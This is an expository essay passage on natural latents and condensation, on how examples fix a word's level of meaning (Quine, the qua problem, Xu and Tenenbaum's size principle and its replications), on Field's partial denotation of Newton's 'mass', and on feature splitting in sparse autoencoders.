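When condensation is imperfect, the best choice also depends on how often guests make each request. A perfect condensation has the lowest possible cost for every request, so it is best whatever guests tend to ask. The two batches of 1,000 coin flips have no perfect condensation. If we label the first batch's rounded frequency with both batches, a request for the first batch has no excess cost. A request for the second has an excess cost equal to the redundancy error, and a request for both has an excess cost equal to the mediation error.

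Which latent in the earlier table is best now depends on how often guests ask for both batches compared with the second alone. If they ask for each equally often, rounding to 16 bins has the lowest average cost. If they ask for both twenty times as often, the exact count is better, because its mediation error is zero. If they ask for both only a twentieth as often, a constant is best. So when a condensation is imperfect, what people tend to ask can determine how precise the shared latent should be.

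### Data that do not condense

Some data have no perfect condensation even without noise. In the earlier example, X1 and X2 are fair coin flips and X3 records whether they differ. No two of these variables share any information, so the first condition leaves only three separate latents, one for each variable. A request for all three variables then takes 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits because any two of them determine the third.

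We could instead label X1 with {1, 3} and X2 with {2, 3} and store nothing else. Every request then needs the minimum number of bits except a request for X3 alone, which needs 2 bits instead of 1. By symmetry, there are two similar arrangements in which the request for X1 alone or X2 alone needs the extra bit. So four arrangements each use one extra bit on one request, but they differ in which variables share a latent. If Carol uses one and Dan another, the agreement theorem doesn't apply to them.

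Demski notes that some data can't be condensed even approximately, and attributes this to negative interaction information. Interaction information measures what three variables have in common. It is negative when learning one variable makes the other two dependent, as it does in such data.

### Scales that run together

In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for conditions loose enough for realistic data but strict enough to keep people's concepts aligned. One candidate, called almost perfect condensation, requires that there be few latents and that any sufficiently large sample of the givens in a latent's label determine that latent to within a small error. The latents are also "well-separated" if any two labels differ by enough givens. Labels with a single given are exempt from part of this requirement.

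How closely Carol and Dan agree depends on this separation. If both have almost perfect, well-separated condensations, their latents match one to one. If only Carol's are well-separated, Dan's latents fall into groups, and each group matches one of hers. If neither has well-separated latents, each latent is still nearly determined by a small set of the other person's. Eisenstat describes these results informally and says the theory needs examples that are less artificial. His example uses many dice of unknown bias. Each given is the sum of the rolls of two dice, and each die's bias is a latent labelled with all the sums that include that die.

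The separation requirement causes trouble at intermediate scales. Suppose the givens are measurements at many points in a picture of a tree. One latent describes the tree's approximate position and orientation, and another describes the shape of one branch. To keep the two separate, we must be able to work out the tree latent without measuring the branch. But if the branch is large, we won't know the approximate shape of the tree until we have measured the branch. The difficulty disappears only when the tree is much larger than the branch.

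Without a clear gap between scales, two sets of latents can both satisfy the second condition exactly and still not match one to one. Consider a random walk, in which a position moves up or down by a fixed amount at each step. Carol summarizes the walk by its position near the middle, then by its positions near the middle of each half, and so on. Dan does the same but records the position at slightly different times, so his latents differ from Carol's. Each of Carol's latents can still be inferred with fair confidence from a few of Dan's.

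The Ising model near its transition is a harder case. Its regions of aligned magnets contain smaller islands with similar shapes, which contain smaller islands again. Physicists describe it with averages over larger and larger blocks, and Eisenstat leaves how two such schemes would correspond as an open problem. On this evidence, the agreement is firmest for levels that distinct sets of examples separate, like "fir" and "tree" in the four-tree model. On a continuous range of scales, people may be able to translate between their concepts without sharing them.

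### Where the given variables come from

Condensation removes the need to choose between levels for a fixed set of givens, but someone still has to supply the givens. Demski prefers to read them as questions of interest to us. He points out that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, and that givens can be variables we already believe in, even if we can't observe them. Carol and Dan must agree that these variables exist, but they don't have to know their values.

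The choice of givens has a large effect on the structure. If the only givens are the two firs, G and S1 have the same label and merge. Adding one acacia separates them. If the givens are instead the species latents for firs and acacias, the fir-specific traits drop to the bottom of the structure because only one given contains them.

In the notebook version of the theory, the size of each given also matters. Recording one coin flip takes a whole bit even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, so a notebook about the coin's bias saves nothing when every given is a single flip, but saves more bits than it takes up when every given is a long run of flips.

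The labels are also fixed in advance, so an observer must know which trees a latent is about. If nobody knew which of the four trees were firs, the latent for fir traits would need the label of every tree that might be one. It would then fail the first condition, because nobody can learn what firs are like from an acacia.

Demski's main doubts are that the rules of the information desk ignore the computation needed to produce an answer, and that the fixed tags seem artificial to him. If the top notebook could instead list which others to fetch, the clerks could store a compressed answer to every possible request and fetch only the one they need, without any notebooks on common themes. Those notebooks might become useful again if the rules counted storage as well as retrieval, but that would be a different theory. The agreement theorem therefore supports a claim about human concepts only to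 the extent that human memory has constraints like the desk's.

According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach is too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what agents can have in common without assuming this. Demski replies that the mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct up to isomorphism. Both points are compatible if "correct" means correct for particular givens. For example, people who ask only about the sizes of donuts and people who also ask about flavour can each condense perfectly and still have different concepts.

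Even people with the same givens need to learn which label goes with which word. When a parent points at T1 and says "tree", the child could match the word to any of three labels that include T1: T1 alone, the two firs, or all four trees.

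## How examples tie a word to one level

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist in a community whose language no outsider understands. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but Quine argued that the word could equally apply to undetached rabbit parts or to rabbit stages, the brief slices of time that make up a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing doesn't separate them, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and at some of its parts. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help, because the linguist has to use a local word for "same". A linguist who thinks "gavagai" means rabbit parts can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as".

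The theory of natural latents doesn't distinguish between rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts as meanings of "gavagai". Anyone who knows where one of these is also knows where the others are, so the three variables are isomorphic and count as one latent. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict when people will say "gavagai". But when a parent points at a fir and says "tree", the child has to choose between meanings that carry different information. A child who takes "tree" to mean "fir" will make mistakes, such as denying that an acacia is a tree.

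### One sample, several kinds

Philosophers call the nested case the *qua* problem, which Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discuss in *Language and Reality* (1987). It arises for causal theories of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. In the simplest version, someone introduces the word "tiger" by applying it to a sample, and later speakers pick up the word from earlier ones. The word then refers to everything of the same kind as the sample. But the sample is a tiger, a mammal and an animal at once, and its causal connection to the word is the same whichever kind we have in mind, so the theory doesn't determine whether the speaker named it *qua* tiger (as a tiger) or *qua* animal.

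Devitt and Sterelny conclude that a causal theory must be partly descriptive. The person who names the sample must also think of it as belonging to a certain sort of kind. This narrows the choice of kind, but it raises the question of how that person's thoughts came to be about one sort of kind rather than another.

Devitt also holds that speakers ground a word many times by applying it to new samples. Repetition rules out some candidate meanings. If the first tiger was male and the second is female, "tiger" doesn't mean male tiger. But repetition can't rule out a broader kind, because every tiger is also a mammal and an animal. If new samples could only rule out candidates, "animal" would be as good a candidate after a thousand tigers as after one.

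### Eligible meanings

David Lewis proposed in the early 1980s that some properties are more eligible than others to be the meaning of a word, because they are more natural. In his theory, the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. The correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances how eligible the meanings are against how well they fit people's use of the words.

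This handles contrived candidates well. "Tiger before 2030 and toaster afterwards" fits everything anyone has said about tigers so far, but it is less eligible than "tiger" because its definition is longer.

Nested candidates are harder to choose between, because "tiger", "mammal" and "animal" all stand for reasonably natural kinds. Nobody can write out their definitions in terms of mass and charge to see which is shortest. Even if a complete ranking showed that "animal" was the most eligible, eligibility would favour that meaning for every word introduced by pointing at a tiger, including "tiger". English has separate words for all three kinds, so use must determine which kind each word names.

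Natural latents have a similar problem, although "natural" means something different here. For Lewis, a property has a fixed degree of naturalness, whereas a latent is natural only over certain parts. We could try to rank G, the information about trees in general, against (G, S1), which adds the information about firs, by counting how many two-part divisions of a sample give each one, including divisions that leave some trees out. With two firs and two acacias, nine divisions give G and seven give (G, S1). If we replace one acacia with a third fir, seven give G and 18 give (G, S1). The ranking reverses even though only our sample has changed.

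### The basic level

There is good evidence that people treat one level as special. In 1976, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked people to list the attributes of categories at three levels of generality, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. People listed few attributes for furniture, many more for chair, and hardly any extra for kitchen chair. Rosch called the middle level *basic*, the one above it *superordinate* and the one below it *subordinate*. The basic level was also the most general one at which members of a category had similar shapes and people handled them with similar movements.

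The researchers had expected kinds such as maple and oak to be basic, but for their American participants the basic level was "tree". This means that, for these participants, trees shared much more information with each other than plants did, and knowing the kind of tree added little. The four-tree model would need a larger G and a smaller S1 to represent them, and might need a larger S1 to represent a forester.

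Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* that assuming every new word names a basic-level category would let learners identify the meaning of "dog" but make "Dalmatian" and "animal" harder to learn. They also distinguish between the words in a language and how often people use them. Most words for kinds of object name subordinate categories, because there are so many of those, but Rosch's participants almost always used basic-level names when they named objects spontaneously. Someone who hears an unfamiliar word for a dog therefore has a good reason to guess that it means "dog", but that reason comes from how often people use basic-level names and doesn't imply that "Dalmatian" is a less natural meaning.

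### Three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum's own proposal uses Bayesian inference. Suppose someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The learner considers several hypotheses about which objects the word covers, each with a prior probability. The learner also assumes that the speaker picks examples at random from the objects the word covers. If hypothesis h covers |h| objects, the probability of any particular one as an example is 1/|h|. For n examples X, all covered by h, the likelihood is

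P(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n

If a candidate category h fails to cover even one of the examples, its likelihood is zero. Among categories that cover them all, smaller ones make the examples more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the *size principle*.

To see how it works, suppose the categories Dalmatian, dog and animal have sizes 1, 10 and 100, with prior probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. These numbers are only illustrative, but the high prior for "dog" reflects people's preference for basic-level names. After one Dalmatian, we multiply each prior by its likelihood:

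Dalmatian: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05  
Dog: 0.85 × 1/10 = 0.085  
Animal: 0.10 × 1/100 = 0.001

Dividing each result by their sum, 0.136, gives the second row of this table. Further Dalmatians give the other rows.

| Dalmatians seen | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Below 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Below 0.001 |

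When a new word is applied to one Dalmatian, "dog" is still its most probable meaning, but after three Dalmatians, "Dalmatian" is almost certain. Although the three examples don't rule out "dog", they make it improbable, because three dogs chosen at random would all be Dalmatians only once in a thousand times. Xu and Tenenbaum call this a suspicious coincidence. The causal theory lacked this kind of evidence, which allows further samples to count against a broader kind without eliminating it.

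Other examples lead to other levels. A Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt rule out "Dalmatian" and favor "dog" over "animal" by 8,500 to 1. A Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig leave only "animal".

The calculation also measures how much a speaker conveys by choosing the example. Each Dalmatian multiplies the odds of "Dalmatian" over "dog" by ten, which is log2 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of evidence. A learner who only checked whether each hypothesis allowed the example would get no evidence for one over the other, because both allow it.

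The prior in this model plays a similar role to eligibility in Lewis's theory, and the likelihood a similar role to fit with use. But Lewis wanted to know what makes a word mean what it does, whereas Xu and Tenenbaum want to explain how a learner finds out what it means. Their model could describe learning perfectly without explaining why "fep" meant Dalmatian when the speaker used it.

### What adults and children chose

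To test the model, Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The students had to help Mr. Frog, a puppet who spoke another language, find more objects of the same kind. They saw a new name given to either one object or three, then chose which of 24 other objects it applied to. For a Dalmatian, the 24 were two other Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles.

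The researchers then ran two experiments with children aged three and four, 36 in each, using real toys. In the first, the children could pick as many of the 24 toys as they liked. The results were broadly in the predicted direction but noisy, perhaps because some children were reluctant to pick more than a few toys. In the second, the experimenter held up ten toys in turn and asked about each, "Is this a fep?"

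The table shows what percentage of matching objects the students and the children in the second experiment extended the word to, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples | Students: same basic category | Students: same superordinate category | Children: same basic category | Children: same superordinate category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three from one subordinate category | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
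| Three from one basic category | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three from one superordinate category | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Both groups extended the word less widely after three very similar objects than after one, and more widely when the examples were more varied. In the illustrative calculation, the probability that a terrier is a fep likewise falls from 0.63 after one Dalmatian to 0.02 after three. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses that cover terriers.

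The second experiment with children also tested whether naming one object repeatedly has the same effect as naming several objects. In the one-object condition, the experimenter picked up the same toy, such as a pepper, three times and named it each time. These children heard the name as often as those who saw three toys of the same kind, but they extended it to 40% of the basic-level matches, compared with 6% for the children who saw three toys.

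This bears a little on Quine's example. Three presentations of one pepper show three pepper stages but only one pepper. If the children had treated each stage as an independent example, they should have narrowed the word's meaning as they did after seeing three peppers. They seem instead to have counted whole objects. This evidence isn't decisive, because someone who thought in stages could discount three stages so close together in time, and a determined linguist could still translate the children's words as names for stages.

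To compare the model with these choices, Xu and Tenenbaum had to give it categories, sizes and priors. They asked the students how similar pairs of objects were and used the answers to build a tree of nested clusters. They used the average dissimilarity of the objects in a cluster as a measure of its size. A cluster's prior depended on how much more similar its members were to one another than to the nearest objects outside it. For example, the cluster of all dogs had a prior nearly six times that of a cluster of dogs with a lot of white on their bodies.

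With these settings, the correlation between the model's predictions and the students' choices was 0.89. It rose to 0.99 when the researchers made the priors of "dog", "truck" and "pepper" ten times larger. For the children, the same change lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.91 to 0.89. Adults' strong preference for the basic level may therefore be partly a habit they acquire as they learn how people name things.

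The researchers also tried simpler methods. Without the size principle, the model didn't narrow its generalizations enough after three Dalmatians. A model that always chose the smallest category containing the examples did well with three examples but generalized far too little from one. A model that relied only on the most probable hypothesis didn't become more confident about "dog" after three kinds of dog than after one Dalmatian, whereas people did.

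### A dispute about timing

In 2011, Spencer, Perone and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Learning Words in Space and Time*. When three Dalmatians appear side by side, people can easily compare them, so they notice and remember the details the dogs share. This could lead people to restrict the word to Dalmatians without reasoning about how the speaker chose the examples. The researchers predicted that the effect would disappear if people saw the examples one at a time.

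The first experiment showed all the objects together and reproduced Xu and Tenenbaum's result. In the next two, each object was visible for only a second at a time, and the effect reversed: people extended the word to other dogs more often after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one. If this were generally true, the size principle would explain little about everyday word learning, because children mostly meet the examples of a word on separate occasions.

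Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the two studies also differed in the order of the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum's students had seen the single objects before the sets of three, while participants in the two experiments where the effect reversed had seen sets of three very similar objects first. Lewis and Frank varied timing, order and two other details of the procedure in 12 experiments with 50 online participants each. They measured the effect by Cohen's *d*, a difference in standard deviations, which is positive here when people narrow the word's meaning after three examples.

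| Timing | Single objects first | Sets of three first |
|---|---|---|
| All examples in view together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| One example at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

When single objects came first, the effect was large regardless of timing. When sets of three came first, the effect disappeared, and it tended to reverse when the examples were shown one at a time, though it was clearly below zero in only one of those three experiments. Across all the studies, including the earlier ones, order strongly influenced the size of the effect, while timing alone had no reliable influence.

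The size principle may explain why order matters. People who have just seen three Dalmatians may treat the next one as a fourth example. In the illustrative calculation, a fourth Dalmatian raises the probability of "Dalmatian" to above 0.99, so people would extend the word no further after the supposedly single example than after the three. This explanation fits poorly with the finding that it made no difference whether the fourth Dalmatian had the same name as the first three or a new one, since learners normally expect different words to have different meanings. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants paid little attention to the names, which they never had to remember. If so, the task may measure how people judge the intended category from the examples on a screen more than how they learn words.

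The experiments with children avoid the problem of order because Xu and Tenenbaum assigned different children to the one-object and three-object conditions. But Lewis and Frank's participants were adults, so their results don't show how children respond when the examples are far apart in time.

Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues turned the comparison explanation into a computer model in a 2021 paper whose title also begins *Learning Words in Space and Time*. The model simulates populations of neurons whose activity depends on where and when objects appear. It fitted the data from the three 2011 experiments better than a version of the Bayesian model that could apply the size principle to some experiments and not others. The principle might not apply, for instance, when a learner sees Dalmatians one at a time and takes them for repeated views of one dog, which should count as a single example.

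The Bayesian version fits these data less well because it can remove the effect but can't reverse it. If three Dalmatians count as one, it predicts the same response to three as to one. But in the 2011 experiments, timing and order changed together, so a better fit to those data can't establish which change caused the reversal. Lewis and Frank's results point to order as the main cause. Lewis and Frank don't fully explain the reversal, but they speculate that seeing objects briefly, one at a time, may leave people less sure how narrow the word is.

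### Where the examples come from

The size principle applies only if the examples are a fair sample of what the word covers. Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether learners take this into account, using unfamiliar computer-drawn objects. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three similar objects and called each a fep. In the other, she called one object a fep and promised the child a sticker for finding two more. To be safe, the children picked objects very like the first, and the experimenter confirmed that they were right.

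Both groups saw nearly the same examples with the same name. Children in the first group restricted the word to the subordinate category, while those who had picked the objects themselves extended it to the basic category, as did adults in the same situation. This is the right inference in the Bayesian model. A child who doesn't know what "fep" means can't be sampling from its meaning, so the extra examples show only that the word covers them. In the Dalmatian calculation, two examples picked by the learner would leave the probability of "dog" at 0.63 instead of reducing it to 0.02.

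How much an example tells a child also depends on which objects the speaker could have pointed at. If a parent in a wood with 10 firs and 90 acacias points at random to trees that the word covers, a single fir makes "fir" ten times more likely relative to "tree". In a wood with 90 firs and 10 acacias, a fir makes it only 100/90 ≈ 1.11 times more likely, and the child would have to see 22 firs to get the same evidence. If only firs grow there, no number of examples would help. Xu and Tenenbaum's measure of size, the dissimilarity within a category, would give a different answer because it depends on how varied firs and trees are, not on how many of each grow nearby. Their experiments don't settle which measure learners use outdoors.

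Words that the learner already knows can replace much of this evidence. Children tend to assume that no two words have exactly the same meaning. If a child already knows "dog", we can set the prior probability that "fep" means dog to zero. After one Dalmatian, the probability that "fep" means Dalmatian is then 0.05/0.051 ≈ 0.98, the same as after three Dalmatians for a child who didn't know "dog". A speaker can also help by saying that a fep is a kind of dog, or by pointing to a Labrador and saying that it isn't a fep.

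A child can therefore use the basic level as a starting point. Parents mostly name objects at that level, and once the child knows those names, they need fewer examples to attach other words to the levels above and below. A stronger assumption, that each object has only one name, would help with the first few words but prevent the child from learning that a Dalmatian is also a dog.

### Where the hierarchy comes from

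The size principle chooses among categories that the learner already has. Xu and Tenenbaum explain that a learner who instead gave equal prior probability to every possible set of objects would never apply the word to anything new. The smallest set containing the examples would always have the highest likelihood, and that set is just the examples themselves. This supports the conclusion Wentworth and Lorell reached by counting possible meanings, that learners must rule out most meanings before they hear the word.

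In the experiments, the hierarchy came from similarity judgments by the students, who were adult English speakers. They made these judgments after the word task and were told to consider the same aspects of the objects as before. The resulting tree is a reasonable summary of the categories they used, but it doesn't show how they acquired them. Xu and Tenenbaum leave that question open, along with whether young children have a real hierarchy of categories or only a sense that some words cover a wide range of similar things and others a narrow range.

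Natural latents could help fill this gap. In the condensation of the four trees, the three labels that include the fir T1 can serve as the child's hypotheses. They cover one, two and four trees. If the child starts with no preference among them and hears "tree" applied to T1, their probabilities become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the parent then applies the word to T2, the label for just T1 is ruled out, and the label for the two firs is four times as probable as the label for all four trees. A third example, T3, is an acacia, so only the label for all four trees remains.

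Categories with fewer members have finer latents, so the size principle favours the finest level that covers all the examples. The latents could also supply priors. Xu and Tenenbaum gave a higher prior to categories whose members stand out from their nearest neighbours, and a condensation measures something similar. For example, 3 bits of S1 set the firs apart. A grouping whose members have nothing extra in common, such as one fir and one acacia, has no latent of its own, so the child need not consider it as a meaning.

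The agreement theorem would then explain why parent and child have the same list, provided that both have condensed the same data well. Neither theory requires the list to form a tree. In a furniture shop, a word might refer to a kind of object, such as a chair, or to a material, such as wood, and these categories cut across each other. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss experiments in which Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell asked people whether they would rather call something unfamiliar "a blicket", which names an object, or "some blicket", which names a substance. People tended to choose "some blicket" when they saw one thing with a complex, irregular shape, but "a blicket" when they saw several things with the same irregular shape and the same material. If the word named only a substance, it would be a strange coincidence for all the samples to have the same odd shape.

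One difficulty is that the labels in a condensation already specify which trees belong together. Forum discussions of natural latents raise this as a worry about circularity: we can't find out what dogs have in common without first collecting some dogs, and we can't collect dogs without knowing what they have in common. Defenders of the theory reply that clustering algorithms face the same difficulty and overcome it. A typical algorithm has two rules:

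membership = f(data, cluster properties)  
cluster properties = g(data, membership)

Each rule depends on the result of the other, but they impose different requirements, and usually only a few solutions satisfy both.

Suppose six trees have leaves that are 1, 2, 5, 6, 30 and 31 millimetres wide. The first rule puts each tree in the cluster with the nearest average, and the second recalculates the averages. With two clusters, the only solution separates the four narrow-leaved trees from the two broad-leaved ones. With three clusters there are two solutions. One splits the narrow-leaved trees into two pairs, and the other keeps them together and puts each broad-leaved tree in its own cluster. This method doesn't require knowing the kinds of tree in advance, but someone has to choose to measure leaves.

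The rules don't determine how many clusters to look for, and so don't settle the level of detail. Hierarchical clustering, which Xu and Tenenbaum used, avoids that choice by keeping small clusters along with the larger ones that contain them. A child with such a hierarchy would have candidate clusters at several levels before hearing any words for them. If a parent then used one word for the trees with leaves 1, 5 and 30 millimetres wide, only the cluster of all six trees would contain all the examples.

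## When a finer model splits one concept into several

A parent who has called only firs "trees" can still show a child that the word is broader by pointing at an acacia and calling it a tree. No speaker can give such an example when the possible meanings agree on everything anyone has encountered and differ only under a theory nobody has thought of yet.

### Newton's "mass"

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Isaac Newton's word "mass" was in this position. Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass stays the same however it moves. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, no quantity has both properties. A body's rest mass, m, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass, M, depends on its speed v relative to the observer:

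M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light. The body's momentum is Mv, so relativistic mass satisfies Newton's equation but changes with motion. Rest mass doesn't change, but multiplying it by the velocity gives too little momentum. Fleisner (2012), in *La referencia del término de magnitud física "masa"*, describes classical mass as a function that assigns a number to each body once we choose a unit, and relativistic mass as a function that also needs a frame of reference.

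At everyday speeds, M and m are almost equal. For a 1,000-kilogram car travelling at 30 metres per second, M exceeds m by 5 parts in 10^15, or 5 billionths of a gram. For the Earth, which orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, the gap is 5 parts in a billion. At half the speed of light, M is about 15.5% greater than m (1/√0.75 ≈ 1.155). Newton knew of nothing except light that moved anywhere near that fast.

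Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newton was talking about. In his terms, "mass" *partially denoted* each of them and fully denoted neither. A sentence containing "mass" is true if it is true whichever quantity we assign to the word, false if it is false either way, and otherwise has no determinate truth value.

| Newton's sentence | As rest mass | As relativistic mass | Result |
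|---|---|---|---|
| This object, just weighed, has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kg | True | True | True |
| Accelerating a body uniformly between two given velocities takes more force if its mass is greater | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Indeterminate |
| Mass does not depend on motion | True | False | Indeterminate |
| The last two sentences together | False | False | False |

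Partial denotation differs from ordinary ambiguity. Someone who says "bank" means either a riverside or a business each time, but Newton's "mass" partially denoted both quantities every time he used it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Field's claim as narrower than arguments, such as Quine's, that reference is indeterminate in general, because it applies only to some words.

In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field adds an older example. Before Newton, people didn't distinguish mass from weight, and at the Earth's surface the two correlate almost perfectly. But a rock on the Moon with twice the mass of a rock on Earth weighs only about a third as much. Field holds that there is no fact about whether the Moon rock is "heavier" in the pre-Newtonian sense. In effect, Newton discovered that "heavier than" was indeterminate, and Einstein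 discovered the same about "more massive than". Future physicists may find more distinctions that we miss.

### Was the reference determinate after all?

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton's word referred to rest mass, and that "mass" has only this meaning in modern physics. Usage has since moved closer to their view. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that physicists had used relativistic mass less and less over the previous fifteen years, partly because of standard practice in particle physics. Some still defend it, including Petkov, who in *On Relativistic Mass* disputes the translation of a letter in which Einstein seems to advise against it. But a convention that physicists adopted after 1905 is weak evidence of what Newton meant in 1687. If physicists had kept the name "mass" for momentum divided by velocity, they could have claimed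 just as reasonably that Newton meant that.

A different defence of stable reference depends on how many candidates there are. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, compares reference to counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and a bag of them weighs 52, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because there are no fractional coins. Similarly, two theories can disagree about some properties of mass and still refer to the same thing, if no other nearby candidate fits as well.

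Norton is answering the historian Thomas Kuhn, who held that Newton's and Einstein's words have different referents. His reply is convincing against Kuhn, since the masses the two theories give the Moon differ by a barely measurable amount. It is less effective against Field, because relativity supplies two close candidates. Norton loosely describes mass as the property that measures a body's resistance to acceleration, but at high speed that resistance depends on the direction of the push. With force defined as it is today, the force needed per unit of acceleration is M if we push the body sideways and m/(1 − v²/c²)^(3/2) if we push it along its direction of motion. At half the speed of light these are 1.15m and 1.54m. Petkov notes that Einstein defined separate "transverse" and "longitudinal" masses in 1905.

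Philip Kitcher proposed that a word's reference can vary with context. On his account, a word can have several originating events, and each use refers to whatever was involved in the event that prompted that use. Newton's "mass" could then refer to rest mass in one sentence and relativistic mass in another. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, discusses a problem with this proposal: we use hindsight to select the beliefs that fix the reference, while the people at the time did not. Newton did not know of the distinction, so he had no reason to treat his own sentences differently. Thorsteinsson turns to partial reference to get around this problem.

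A definition can also include the context. Hao argues in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that a description of a word's referent can remain exactly true through a change of theory if it includes the relevant experimental conditions. For mass, these would include low speed. That would preserve much of what Newton said, but at low speed both quantities fit the description as closely as anyone can measure.

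Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms. He argues that this is normally harmless because it doesn't usually make the terms' reference indeterminate. "Mass" looks like an exception, since its reference depends on whether the definition includes the momentum equation or constancy. In 1979, Papineau had objected to Field that if many of our own scientific terms are indeterminate, as Field believes, we can't use them to establish that any of Newton's sentences are determinately true. Field could answer that the sentence about the weighed object would still be determinately true after another split, so long as all the new candidates still match for slow bodies.

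Stephen Leeds allows that words in past theories can be indeterminate but denies that our own can be. As Field reconstructs his view, the rule that "mass" refers to mass and nothing else is all there is to reference in our own language. In a later paper, Field explains how this rule could hold even if "mass" had more than one candidate. "Refers" would be indeterminate too, and every acceptable assignment would interpret the two words together so that the rule was true. Field grants that this doesn't answer Leeds, because it assumes that "mass" can be indeterminate. He therefore tries to make sense of indeterminacy in our own language without relying on any theory of reference.

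### Slow bodies and fast bodies as parts

The dispute looks simpler in terms of latents. Suppose the parts are records of one body at several widely separated times, each giving the body's speed and momentum. The observer doesn't know the body's mass and can't predict its speed at one time from its speed at another. If the body is always slow, the observer can work out either kind of mass from any record, as precisely as the instruments allow, and either kind makes the records independent, so the two are the same latent. An observer would have to measure mass to about 48 binary digits to distinguish them for the car, but only to three for a body moving at half the speed of light.

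Now suppose the speeds vary unpredictably up to nearly the speed of light. Rest mass is still a natural latent, because every record gives it:

m = (p/v) √(1 − v²/c²)

where p is the momentum. Relativistic mass no longer qualifies, since nobody can work out its value at one time from a record made at another.

Fast bodies don't always favour rest mass, though. Suppose one part contains only a body's total energy, E, and the other only the ratio of its momentum to its velocity. Neither part reveals the speed or the rest mass, but both reveal the relativistic mass:

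M = E/c² = p/v

Relativistic mass is the natural latent over these two parts. A better theory separates the candidates, but the choice of parts still determines which of them is natural. People very often use "mass" to compare the same body at different times, which may help explain why physicists came to prefer rest mass. But Newton had records only of slow bodies, for which both divisions give the same latent.

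Wentworth and Lorell ask when scientific concepts are guaranteed to carry over to new theories, as when general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity. By their translation theorem, Newton's mass has a counterpart in Einstein's model for slow bodies, at least approximately. But the theorem doesn't settle whether that counterpart is rest mass or relativistic mass for fast bodies, where the two differ. This supports Field's view that Newton's word "mass" didn't refer determinately to either one, to the extent that Newton's observations determined what he meant. Defending a determinate answer would require showing that something else, such as his belief that mass is constant, mattered more than his belief that momentum is mass times velocity.

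Even within Newton's physics, "mass" covers two quantities that could have differed. Fleisner points out that inertial mass, which resists acceleration, and gravitational mass, which determines the pull of gravity, have different definitions. Experiments found them to be equal, but the definitions don't require it. For an observer who is certain they are equal, they form one latent under every division. If a more precise experiment found a difference, we would again have to choose which one "mass" names.

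### Larger dictionaries and split features

In neural networks, researchers can make the description finer and see what happens to a concept. A common tool for finding the human-readable concepts that Wentworth and Lorell cite is the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger model as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. Each entry, or *feature*, is a direction in that activity, and researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it. (The literature also calls these entries "latents", but they don't have to satisfy mediation or redundancy.)

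A larger dictionary often breaks one feature into several, which researchers call *feature splitting*. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a feature as split when the set of inputs that activates it is approximately the union of the sets that activate the narrower features, and those sets hardly overlap. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but no general feature for punctuation.

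This resembles what happened to "mass", except that the data stay the same and only the size of the dictionary changes. A split is only weak evidence that the data have levels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey that describes splitting in the language model GPT-2 small, notes that the training objective can favour a split even when the underlying features have no structure at multiple scales.

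Some researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that don't break down further. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this partly by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar existing features. Others improved the smaller dictionary's performance, so it must have been incomplete. A larger dictionary therefore does more than subdivide the features of a smaller one, and the two don't form neatly nested levels.

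Next, they trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary entries of the first. Many features of the larger, more detailed dictionary turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not atomic. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for canonical units by other methods or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

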